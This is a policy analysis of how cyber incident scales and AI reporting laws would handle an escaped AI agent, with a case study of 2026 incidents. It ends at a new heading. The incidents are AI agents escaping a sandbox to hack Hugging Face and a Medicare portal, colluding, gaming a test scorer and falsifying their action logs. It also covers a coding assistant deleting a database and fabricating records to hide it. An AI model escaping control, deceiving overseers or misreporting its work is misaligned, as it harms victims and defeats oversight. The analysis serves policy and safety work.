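The *Update* is a draft revision of the 2016 national response plan that puts PPD-41 into practice. CISA took comments on it until February 2025, and Matthews's Newsweek article *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* still described it as a draft in late November 2026. The 2016 plan therefore seems to be the official one, although the draft is a better guide to how agencies now expect to work.

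PPD-41 is probably still in force. Presidential directives normally stay in effect until a president revokes or replaces them, and there is no public sign that Trump has done either. DiMolfetta reported in *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* that the administration planned to re-examine PPD-41 alongside a cyber strategy then due in January 2026. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy noted in *Trump EO Aims to Streamline Critical Infrastructure Resilience* that an earlier executive order on infrastructure had left the directive out of a review of response policies. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* rescinded two older cyber directives, but not PPD-41.

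### The score beneath the scale

Under US-CERT's guidelines, federal civilian agencies must report a possible compromise within one hour of their security staff identifying it, using their best estimates where they lack facts. US-CERT then has an hour to send back a risk rating. To do this quickly, it uses a scoring system with eight categories.

Analysts choose one answer in each category, and each answer has a score. They multiply the score by the category's weight and add up the results, as *Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region* explains. The total is a weighted average between 0 and 100:

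score = (*w*₁ × *s*₁) + (*w*₂ × *s*₂) + … + (*w*₈ × *s*₈), where the weights add up to 1

Anyone can try the method in US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, but the demo uses hypothetical settings that differ from the agency's own. The weights and scores below are therefore invented too. Suppose a criminal gang steals data from a regional electricity company's control system and then disables the system, cutting off customers' power.

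| Category | Analysts' answer | Score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional impact | A critical service is down | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Observed activity | The attackers have caused damage | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Location of activity | Critical systems | 80 | 15% | 12 |
| Actor | Criminal gang | 50 | 10% | 5 |
| Information impact | Theft of data from a critical system | 60 | 10% | 6 |
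| Recoverability | Predictable, with extra resources | 40 | 10% | 4 |
| Cross-sector dependency | Many industries need electricity | 90 | 10% | 9 |
| Potential impact | Serious if the company lost all service | 60 | 15% | 9 |
| **Total** | | | **100%** | **75** |

If the attackers turned out to be a foreign intelligence service, and that answer scored 100, the total would rise only to 80. Because the total is a weighted average, one alarming answer can't raise it by more than its category's weight. This keeps analysts from overreacting to a single fact, but it also limits how much an important fact can count.

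### Does the scale rank incidents consistently?

In *Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events*, Harry and Gallagher (2017) argued that PPD-41 gave officials no standard way to place an incident on its scale. Their example was the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures, which had made an unflattering film about North Korea's leader. An official who saw only damage to one company could have chosen level 1. Another might have chosen level 3, because threats against cinemas that showed the film looked like an assault on free speech. The incident could have reached level 4 if it had led to American military retaliation and a North Korean response.

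Harry and Gallagher, of the University of Maryland, also objected that the scale ties levels to the type of action observed. It ranks damage to computer hardware high, for example, but such damage matters much more at an electricity company than at a youth soccer league.

The scoring system partly meets these objections, because it makes analysts answer the same questions each time and accounts for how much other industries depend on the victim. Harry and Gallagher thought the new reporting rules asked for useful distinctions, but that the answers were still subjective and came only after an incident. In CISA's draft plan, the scale is still a "qualitative baseline", and the agencies in the Cyber Response Group decide the final level by consensus. If they can't agree, the National Security Council decides.

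That is tolerable for familiar attacks, because officials can compare a new ransomware case with hundreds of old ones. It would work less well for an unprecedented event, which one agency might see as a software fault and another as a national emergency.

Harry and Gallagher proposed an index based on how much of an organisation an attack disrupts, how badly and for how long. They applied it to 3,900 reported attacks that had flooded companies' servers with traffic, and only five were severe enough to be a priority for prevention and perhaps to warrant government involvement. This is a good argument for a demanding scale, since officials who escalated every attack would have no time for the five severe ones. But an intruder that wasn't yet disrupting anything would score close to zero on this index.

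### Britain's six categories

Britain numbers its categories in the opposite direction, so that category 1 is the worst. NCSC's *Categorising UK cyber incidents* (2023) sets them out, with the responders for each. (The NCSC is the National Cyber Security Centre.)

| Category | What has happened | Who usually leads |
|---|---|---|
| 1. National cyber emergency | Sustained disruption of essential services or an effect on national security, with severe economic or social consequences or deaths | Ministers and the Cabinet Office |
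| 2. Highly significant | Serious impact on central government, essential services, much of the population or the economy | NCSC |
| 3. Significant | Serious impact on a large organisation or local government, or considerable risk to central government or essential services | NCSC |
| 4. Substantial | Serious impact on a medium-sized organisation, or considerable risk to a large one or local government | NCSC or law enforcement |
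| 5. Moderate | Attack on a small organisation, considerable risk to a medium-sized one, or early signs of activity against a large one or the government | Regional or local police |
| 6. Localised | Attack on an individual, or early signs of activity against a small or medium-sized organisation | Local police |

Only the NCSC's incident team and its counterparts in law enforcement may assign a category. The NCSC doesn't need several departments to agree first, which probably makes the British system faster than the American one. According to IT Brew's *UK's CMC to rank cyber incident severity* (2025), the NCSC received 1,957 reports in a year and found that 430 of the incidents needed its support.

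However, an attack must already have had a serious effect to count as category 1 or 2, so risk alone can take an incident no higher than category 3. The American scale is better in this respect, because an imminent threat is enough for level 5.

### Europe's numerical thresholds

The European Union's rules for financial firms leave much less to judgement. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes banks, insurers and similar firms report "major" incidents to their regulators. For an incident that affects critical services, meeting any two of six tests is enough. An incident meets one of the tests if, for example:

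- it affects more than 10 percent of the clients who use a service, or more than 100,000 of them
- it lasts more than 24 hours, or interrupts a critical service for more than two
- it costs the firm more than €100,000, or probably will
- it has an impact in at least two member states

A firm can check most of these without asking whether "demonstrable" harm is "likely". It must also report malicious, unauthorised access that could lead to a loss of data, even if nothing else has gone wrong. This rule can apply before any harm occurs, but it only requires notification.

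DORA also requires a firm to treat small, recurring incidents as one major incident if they occur at least twice in six months, appear to have the same root cause, and together meet the test for a major incident. This prevents a firm from dismissing a persistent problem by judging each incident separately. But each firm counts only its own incidents. If the same intruder broke into forty banks once each, this rule wouldn't combine the forty cases, and someone at a regulator would have to notice the connection.

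### How would an escaped AI agent score?

Suppose an AI agent has escaped its developer's control and copied itself to computers at thirty small firms. It has damaged nothing. One of the firms, an accountancy practice, notices strange network traffic and reports it. With the same invented weights as before, the report might score as follows:

| Category | Likely answer | Points | Points for the electricity company |
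|---|---|---|---|
| Functional impact | None | 0 | 20 |
| Observed activity | An intruder is present | 6 | 10 |
| Location of activity | Ordinary office network | 3 | 12 |
| Actor | Unknown | 5 | 5 |
| Information impact | Suspected, not confirmed | 1 | 6 |
| Recoverability | The firm can wipe its own machines | 0 | 4 |
| Cross-sector dependency | Few others rely on the firm | 1 | 9 |
| Potential impact | Negligible if the firm lost all service | 0 | 9 |
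| **Total** | | **16** | **75** |

Changing the weights could not put the agent ahead of the electricity company's attackers, because it doesn't score higher than they do in any category.

Much of the problem is that the system focuses on the victim. US-CERT defines potential impact as the national effect of a total loss of service at the affected organisation, so it doesn't cover the danger of further spread. Recoverability concerns whether the accountants can get their computers working again, which they can, and not whether anyone can recall the other copies of the agent.

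Sometimes there may be no victim. An agent that earned money online and used it to rent servers would look like a paying customer to the hosting company. PPD-41 defines a cyber incident as something that endangers computers, networks or the information on them, so an agent that only rented machines might not meet that definition.

The scale also assumes that somebody is behind the attack. As Harry and Gallagher describe it, officials are supposed to consider what the attackers meant to cause as well as what they did. Analysts who found the agent's tools on a network would look for a criminal gang or a foreign government. If they traced the agent to a well-known AI company instead, they might conclude that the attack was an embarrassing mistake and rate it lower, even if the company could not stop the agent.

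Even if analysts recognised the agent as a rogue AI and gave it the maximum score as an actor, the total would rise by only five points, to 21. If they also decided that nobody could undo its spread and gave recoverability the maximum score, the total would reach 31, which is still less than half the electricity company's score.

Scoring also depends on officials being able to estimate the impact early. With ransomware they usually can, because they know what earlier gangs did after breaking in. They have no such record for an escaped AI agent, so they would be tempted to score it on the damage so far, which is nothing. If the number of infected firms doubled daily, there would be about 30,000 after ten days, and each firm's report could still score 16. Agencies must tell US-CERT how many systems an incident has affected, but that number isn't one of the eight scored categories.

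PPD-41 allows officials to rate a group of related incidents together, and CISA's draft includes a reminder to consider scope and scale. A good analyst would rate 30,000 break-ins above level 1 if they knew the break-ins were connected. That connection would be difficult to see if an agent entered each firm by a different route and altered its own code, even if it wasn't trying to hide. An MIT thesis, *Quantifying the Severity of a Cybersecurity Incident for Incident Reporting* (2024), proposes a severity score for each organisation that officials could combine across organisations, which would help once they knew which reports belonged together.

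A high score can also be misleading, because an incident can be severe without anyone losing control of the AI. An AI agent that accidentally locked a hospital's records during an authorised task would score highly because a critical service would be down, even if its operator could switch it off in a minute.

### Do officials need to know the cause?

Scales that look only at effects have a reasonable defence. When a hospital loses its computers, patients need the same help whether the cause is a criminal, a faulty update or an AI. A scale that ignored the cause would spare officials an argument about whether an AI system had escaped, which could take days they didn't have. It would also keep them from overreacting to a minor incident just because it involved AI.

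Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre rates events from 1 to 5 by how many organisations lost at least £1,000 and how much they lost in total, according to IT Brew. Both figures can be measured without identifying an attacker. PPD-41's definition of a cyber incident doesn't require an attacker either, and the directive's introduction mentions malfunctions and human error among the dangers. Britain's NCSC, however, defines its categories in terms of cyber attacks.

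This defence works well when the aim is to help victims, but much less well when the aim is to stop a threat that spreads, because large effects may appear only after the best time to act. The cause is then useful evidence about what will happen next, and American officials already use it this way. CISA's draft quotes Jen Easterly, then the agency's director, warning that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon was "burrowing deep into our critical infrastructure" to prepare for destructive attacks in a crisis. She was alarmed by who the group was and what she thought it intended, since dormant access does little damage by itself.

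Responders also need to know the cause to choose the right response. Cleaning one machine at a time may get rid of an ordinary intruder, but not an agent that can reinstall itself from copies elsewhere.

Still, officials could make an effects-based scale much better at catching such an agent. The simplest change would be to score how fast an incident is spreading across organisations. If enough victims report what they find, analysts can measure that speed before they know what is spreading and before it has done any damage.

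## What evidence should be enough to declare a rogue AI emergency?

The cyber scales would rank an escaped AI agent low because they mostly measure damage, and an agent may do none at first. California's and the European Union's reporting rules for advanced AI have much the same weakness, because most of their clauses apply only after someone has been harmed.

### What developers already have to report

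California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The EU's AI Act requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. These companies can follow the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the Act.

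The Californian definitions below come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law. The Code's deadlines come from a law firm's summary, BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. (A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them, and enough computing power, can run the model.)

| Rule | What the company must report | Must harm have occurred? | Deadline |
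|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes to them or removal of them, causing death or bodily injury | Yes | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come true | Yes | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | Yes | 15 days |
| SB 53 | A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk (tests designed to provoke this don't count) | No | 15 days |
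| Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 days |
| Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | The breach is enough | 5 days |
| AI Act | Death of a person | Yes | 10 days |
| AI Act | Serious harm to health, property or the environment | Yes | 15 days |
| AI Act | Infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | The infringement is enough | 15 days, or 2 if widespread |

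SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

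Suppose a model copied itself to servers abroad and hurt nobody. Under SB 53, its developer would have to report this only if the model had used deception to escape and the escape showed that a catastrophe had become materially more likely. If the model had escaped through a security hole that nobody was watching, the law might not require a report. The law also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it would not cover a capable model trained efficiently enough to stay below that threshold.

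SB 53 sets a shorter deadline of 24 hours for developers to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, about incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But this deadline applies only to events that qualify as critical safety incidents. If a developer loses control of a model that hasn't deceived it, the event qualifies only once the model has caused harm.

The Code is stricter in two ways. A cybersecurity breach need not have hurt anyone, and a model copying its own weights out of the company would very likely count as a breach. The Code also requires less evidence about causes. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a company must report a disruption of critical infrastructure if its model is "reasonably suspected" of having caused it. However, companies can comply with the Act in other ways, and Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code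 of Practice* (2025) notes that the Commission could not begin enforcing the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026.

All of these are duties to notify. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review each report and lets it pass reports to the governor or the federal government, but neither step declares an emergency. It makes sense for notification to be easy. The Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, and that evidence of what led to an incident is easily lost before a company notices the incident.

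### Eight criteria and ten incidents

A list of reportable events doesn't tell governments when to step in. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, designed a procedure for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, and then tried it on ten incidents. Assessors work through eight criteria in order:

1. Was AI a cause, and how confident are the assessors?
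2. Do existing rules exclude this kind of incident, as they often do for military uses?
3. Does it involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the removal of a model's weights, or a developer's loss of control?
4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, assessors judge them together.
5. Did it cause a recognised type of harm, and was the harm at least "severe", the fourth of five levels?
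6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Does permanent damage in one country have effects in others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness in other systems or countries?

There are three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means governments need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or help a country that lacks the capacity to respond, and "discard" means no international response is necessary. Anything that meets the third criterion calls for immediate escalation, whether or not it has done harm, much as countries must always notify the WHO of certain diseases. Severe harm that spreads across borders also calls for escalation, while a near miss calls for an alert.

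| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used an AI coding tool for espionage in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without consent, at up to 6,700 an hour | Escalate |
| Researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes | Alert |
| About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking | Escalate |
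| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian police stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, with no confirmed role for AI | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly didn't warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence ran influence campaigns with AI-written fake news | Escalate |
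| A pro-Russian network planted disinformation in material that developers use to train chatbots | Escalate |

The procedure worked best when an incident had a clear beginning, did severe harm by itself and obviously involved AI. The cases of the Grok images and the psychological harm qualified for escalation only because the fourth criterion let assessors add up many small harms. Neither case reached level 4 in any single category of harm, so the result seems to have depended on the assessors' judgement of the total.

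The coding agent is the only case that Gomez and colleagues classed as loss of control. It had researched the maintainer on its own before attacking them in public. Any loss of developer control is supposed to escalate immediately, yet this case got only an alert, and the paper doesn't explain why. Presumably nobody could establish a loss of control because nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model behind it. The operator may have been happy with what the agent did. An alert seems reasonable for one hostile agent that did limited damage, but the case shows that a trigger can fail for lack of information even when its wording covers the event.

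The espionage case, by contrast, is puzzling because it escalated immediately, even though the hackers were misusing a model that its developer, Anthropic, still controlled. None of the three conditions in the third criterion obviously fits. If "loss of developer control" includes misuse by customers, it is hard to see why the coding agent didn't meet that condition too.

### Why existing rules miss incidents

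Gomez and colleagues identify four patterns in the AI Act and SB 53 that lead to missed incidents. One is requiring confirmed harm for risks that call for early action. They write that SB 53's deception clause is the only current trigger that doesn't require confirmed harm, though the Code's clause on cybersecurity breaches also appears not to. A second pattern is judging incidents one at a time, with no rule like DORA's for counting related incidents together.

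A third is using thresholds that people can't test in practice. A developer can't quickly work out whether an incident infringes "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". SB 53's limits of 50 casualties and $1 billion are much clearer, but they leave out a hack that causes documented psychological harm to 10,000 people.

The last pattern is treating continuous harms as separate events. If a harm never stops, a rule will trigger either permanently or never. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which track their normal losses from fraud and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. The same approach could become useful for loss of control. If minor disobedience by AI agents were routine, no single case would justify an alarm, but a sudden increase might.

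They also propose three conditions that together justify escalating before any harm:

- There is little time to intervene.
- Severe, irreversible harm is highly probable if nobody acts.
- No one can see both the danger developing and the harm that results.

The last condition is a good reason not to wait for proof of harm. Gomez and Machado point out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that a developer that notices its model's weights have been removed is unlikely to see what happens to them afterwards. Officials might see the later harm without knowing where it came from. Developers also have the least incentive to report what they see, which is an argument for requiring them to report it.

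The second condition is too strict. Even the removal of a model's weights, which the framework escalates automatically, would probably not meet it, because the thieves might never cause severe harm with them. The threshold formula also does not require severe harm to be highly probable, since a small chance of it can justify a response with minor downsides.

Gomez and colleagues considered 27 possible factors before settling on their criteria. They left out intent because assessors can rarely establish it early, which seems sensible. They also decided that the speed of spread affects only urgency and shouldn't lead to escalation by itself. That is questionable for software that copies itself, because speed determines how much worse things get during a day's delay.

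Ten incidents are a small sample, and the people who designed the criteria also applied them. They acknowledge that other assessors might judge the incidents differently, and recommend exercises with outside participants. More importantly, the test could reveal misses but not the rate of false alarms, because nearly all the incidents were already well known as possible AI harms. To measure that rate, someone would have to apply the criteria to many ordinary bugs, scams and outages. None of the ten incidents involved a model that copied itself or resisted shutdown.

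### How serious does a loss of control have to be?

The Institute for Security and Technology adapted a method that American intelligence analysts developed in the Cold War to warn of missile launches and troop movements. Analysts first list indicators, which are behaviours that would suggest trouble if they occurred. An indication is evidence that one of them has in fact occurred. The institute lists seven indicators for AI:

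- scheming, or secretly pursuing the wrong goals while appearing to behave
- manipulating people
- deceiving them
- avoiding shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without permission
- competently pursuing an unintended goal in a new situation
- drifting away from safe behaviour over time

Its warning levels depend on where indicators appear and how many appear together. At level 1 they appear only in research, and at level 2 isolated cases appear in real use. Two indicators in the same system point to level 3, and three or more in a single case point to level 4. Ritika Verma, one of the framework's designers, explains in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) that the main difference between levels 3 and 4 is whether people can still reverse what is happening.

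One of the institute's examples shows how hard these levels are to apply. In 2025 a coding assistant deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. It then made up more than 4,000 user records to hide the deletion and falsely claimed that the deletion was irreversible. The institute found signs of deception, self-preservation and scheming. Three indicators in a single case, concealment and measurable harm are all signs of level 4, but people quickly contained the incident.

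The wording doesn't make clear whether level 4 requires all of those signs or just one. If one is enough, the scale would treat a deleted database as a nearly irreversible loss of control. If all are necessary, including "widespread" incidents, the scale would reach level 4 too late to respond to a single dangerous escape. The scale is better suited to tracking the general danger over time, and the institute takes no position on the current level.

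Stix and colleagues, at Apollo Research, rank loss of control by its outcomes instead of by the AI's behaviours. They define three degrees, which they call deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. To arrive at these, they reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They put the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion, adapting a $1 billion threshold that the US government used in 2011 for cyberattacks of national importance. Eight of the 12 scenarios fell in the bounded range, and the other four ended in human extinction.

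An authority can apply a dollar threshold after a disaster, but on the first day it would have to guess the damage. Stix and colleagues used the same damage estimate to measure both how severe a scenario was and how hard it was to stop. Their graph therefore has no obvious place for an AI that has done little damage but that nobody can remove, even though an early declaration could help most in such a case. They do warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem" whose start nobody can identify.

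Gruetzemacher starts with how hard it would be to regain control. If regaining control would be impossible, he sees no use in a response plan and would instead work beforehand to make such situations less likely, for example by giving people a physical way to shut down power systems. If it would be possible but extremely damaging, he matches the response to the severity. Class 0 measures disrupt at most a single data centre. Class 1 measures restrict networks or whole cloud regions, and Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure, including electricity, causing catastrophic damage.

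He also describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period when a capable system has escaped but hasn't yet set up backups elsewhere. A declaration would do the most good then, but officials couldn't tell which side of his main distinction the case fell on, because whether they can regain control depends partly on how quickly they act.

### Four standards of evidence

These schemes mostly concern how serious a loss of control is. Officials also need to know how sure they must be that one is happening, and they could choose from at least four standards.

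The lowest standard of evidence is credible suspicion. It requires specific evidence that officials can check, from a source in a position to know, but an AI escape doesn't have to be the most likely explanation. A cloud company's records might meet this standard, but an anonymous post online wouldn't.

A second standard is corroboration by two sources, which should be independent of each other. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a model has escaped, and each source's report is ten times as likely if it has as if it hasn't. Two independent reports raise the probability to about 50 percent. If the second source is only repeating the first, the probability stays at about 9 percent. The rule also undervalues a single excellent source. If a developer reports, with logs to prove it, that its own model has escaped, the declaration shouldn't have to wait for a second source.

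Officials could instead declare an emergency only if an escape is more likely than not. This threshold is easy to explain to the public, but it treats a false alarm as being as bad as a missed escape, whatever response officials are considering.

Finally, officials could wait for confirmed harm, which most of the clauses in SB 53 and the AI Act require. Confirmed harm is hard to fake, and waiting for it would make their decision easier to defend. But being certain of harm is different from being certain that an AI has gone rogue. Officials can know that a hospital outage has put patients in danger without knowing whether a rogue AI caused it. They can also be almost certain that an AI has escaped before it has hurt anyone.

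### One case, day by day

A hypothetical case shows how much the choice could matter. An AI model has escaped to ten rented machines, and the number doubles every day. Responders can clean at most 1,000 machines. Officials know none of this at first and have to work it out from the evidence.

On day 1, a cloud company finds accounts it can't explain. The accounts rent chips suited to running large AI models and pay with earnings from online freelance work, and no person ever seems to log in. Criminals and careless researchers also open strange accounts, so analysts put the chance that an AI has escaped at 2 percent.

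On day 3, investigators find copies of a developer's unreleased model in those accounts and on servers whose owners they can't identify. Thieves could have put them there. Analysts judge that this finding is 15 times as likely if the model escaped as if it didn't, which raises the probability of an escape to 23 percent.

The next day, the developer finds in its logs that the model sent out its weights disguised as a routine backup. Skilled hackers could also have arranged this, so analysts judge it only three times as likely if the model escaped as if it didn't. On day 6, three cloud companies close the accounts, and each time new copies start up elsewhere within the hour. Analysts judge this five times as likely if the model escaped. A hospital's systems fail on day 8, and investigators take until day 10 to confirm that the copies caused it.

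| Day | New evidence | Probability of an escape | Machines | Standard first met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unexplained cloud accounts | 2% | 10 | None |
| 3 | Copies of the model on unknown servers | 23% | 40 | Credible suspicion |
| 4 | The developer's logs | 48% | 80 | Two independent sources |
| 6 | Failed shutdowns | 82% | 320 | More likely than not |
| 10 | Proof that the copies caused the hospital's failure | Nearly certain | 5,120 | Confirmed harm |

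The accounts alone should lead to an investigation but not a declaration, because an authority that declared an emergency on such evidence would be wrong 49 times out of 50. The threat exceeds the responders' capacity partway through day 7. Officials who act on credible suspicion have more than four days before then, those who wait for a second source have more than three, and those who wait until an escape is more likely than not have about a day and a half. By the time anyone confirms harm, there are five times as many machines as responders can clean.

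Waiting for the second source looks worthwhile here before taking any measure that would disrupt other people's business. It takes one day and cuts the chance of a false alarm from about three in four to about one in two. Waiting another two days is harder to justify, because the number of machines quadruples in that time.

The reporting deadlines are too late for this case. Under the Code, a developer that learnt of the breach on day 3 would have until day 8 to report it, by which time there would be 1,280 machines. Under SB 53, it would have until day 18, unless it recognised an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A responsible company would report much sooner, but if an authority relied on these deadlines, the hospital might tell it about the escape before the developer did.

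The result depends heavily on the invented growth rate. If the number of machines doubled weekly, there would be only about 24 on day 10. Even officials who waited for confirmed harm could still contain the threat, though not in time to protect the hospital.

### The case against acting on suspicion

Officials who act early may blame the wrong culprit. The evidence on day 3 fits a theft by a foreign intelligence service almost as well as it fits an escape, and participants in the RAND exercises wanted very different responses to the two. A government that stole a model might try to make its operation look like the work of a rogue AI to avoid blame.

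Hoaxes are another danger. Anyone could rent servers, download a freely available model, and write a script that made it copy itself and send threats. If credible suspicion were enough to take a data centre offline, a hoax would be an easy way to attack a competitor, or a hospital that depended on the data centre. Officials should therefore give more weight to evidence that is hard to fake. In the invented case, the copies were of an unreleased model, which a hoaxer would have had trouble obtaining.

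Even without deception, an authority that always acted at 23 percent would be wrong about three times out of four. If each mistake shut down cloud services, the damage would add up, and companies would have good reason not to report the next set of strange accounts.

These are strong arguments against drastic action on weak evidence, but they don't rule out a limited declaration. The standard can rise with the severity of the response:

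| Evidence | What it could justify |
|---|---|
| Credible suspicion | Preserving records, freezing the suspect accounts, having cloud companies compare what they have found |
| Two independent sources, or one developer with solid proof | Isolating machines that hold copies, warning other governments |
| More likely than not | Suspending wider services at the affected companies |
| Near certainty, and evidence that narrower measures have failed | Shutting down regional networks or power |

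Gruetzemacher similarly argues that shutting down critical infrastructure, the most extreme step, should require "extremely high-confidence verification" and approval at the highest political level, because a shutdown could harm billions of people.

The early steps can also give officials more time to meet the higher standards. If freezing accounts on day 3 slowed the doubling time from one day to two, the threat wouldn't exceed the responders' capacity until day 12. Officials would have more than four extra days to find out whether they were dealing with thieves or an escaped model. If the threat turned out to be a hoax, they would only have frozen some accounts that the hoaxer had opened.

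This approach works less well in the worst cases. Gruetzemacher concedes that officials may be unable to get high-confidence verification quickly, so they might never meet the standard for a drastic step while it could still help. But lowering that standard would make it easier to cause a catastrophe by mistake. Improving the narrower measures would be better, because officials would then rarely have to choose between acting too late and acting on weak evidence. Officials should also be free to skip steps. If a developer proves on the first day that its model has escaped and is spreading, they shouldn't spend a week working up from freezing accounts to stronger measures.

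Confirmed harm isn't necessary at any of these stages. Once officials are nearly certain that an AI has escaped and that narrower measures have failed, they would learn little by waiting for it to injure someone. Victims should always get help, though, whatever turns out to have caused the harm.

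## Would the AI agent break-ins of 2026 have crossed any threshold?

In 2026, AI agents broke into real computer systems, mostly while developers or government testers were measuring how well the agents could hack. None of the known incidents injured anyone, so none would have met a threshold that required confirmed physical harm. The incidents are still the best available test of the thresholds, because OpenAI, Anthropic and others later published much of what they had known and when.

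### Four episodes

The largest case began as a routine test at OpenAI. The company had switched off some safeguards to see what its models could do, and had put the agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents escaped and, between July 11 and 13, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They copied private code and data and took credentials for other Hugging Face systems.

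The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored the test. METR concluded that the main motive for the attack was to learn how that program worked. Some agents also falsified records of their own actions, and METR found successful falsifications, all small, in about 7 percent of the transcripts it checked.

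OpenAI's staff had several warnings. Around May 26, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to agents in a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 5, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal server. They took it offline, rebuilt it and revoked the agents' credentials. Tests resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

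Hugging Face detected the intruders itself and announced the breach on July 16, without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered its own role only after another alert on July 19, when agents were attacking its research systems. On July 20, OpenAI's investigators found credentials that matched ones stolen from Hugging Face, and they told the company. OpenAI (2026) announced the connection on July 21.

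The second episode took much longer to come out. On June 19, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by August 12, after a review of old agent runs. On September 10, it emailed a government inbox for security tips from the public, and staff first saw the message about 36 hours later. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

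Anthropic also found its incidents by looking back. It reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs after OpenAI's announcement and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). The instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one case, harmful software that Claude had published ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident by September 9. That month, Anthropic assessed that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

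In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 17 unsanctioned actions during a hacking test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 15 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure the person who maintained it. A maintainer recognised the attempt and refused the code. The testers had allowed internet access, so the agent had not escaped, but nobody had authorised it to deceive outsiders.

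A dash in the table marks a date that the accounts by OpenAI, IST, Information Age and KQED do not give.

| Episode | Event | Discovery | Victim told | Government told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face by July 16, OpenAI on July 20 | July 20, by OpenAI | – | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI |
| Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 10 (the victim was an agency); Prime Minister's office about September 19 | By September 24 |
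| Anthropic, first three incidents | April onwards | By July 30 | – | – | July 30 |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | – | – | – | – | By September 9 |
| UK AI Security Institute test | July | – | – | The tester was part of the government | August 4 |

An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies about Hugging Face, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The statement doesn't establish whether OpenAI did so before July 21, which matters a good deal for judging the response.

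The Medicare case has the longest fully documented delay. The government heard about the breach 83 days after it happened and 29 days after OpenAI had recorded it. *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken too long. But the government was slow too. The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator didn't learn of the breach until nine days after OpenAI's email. A stricter reporting law would have shortened OpenAI's delay but not the government's.

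### Scoring the Hugging Face case as the evidence came in

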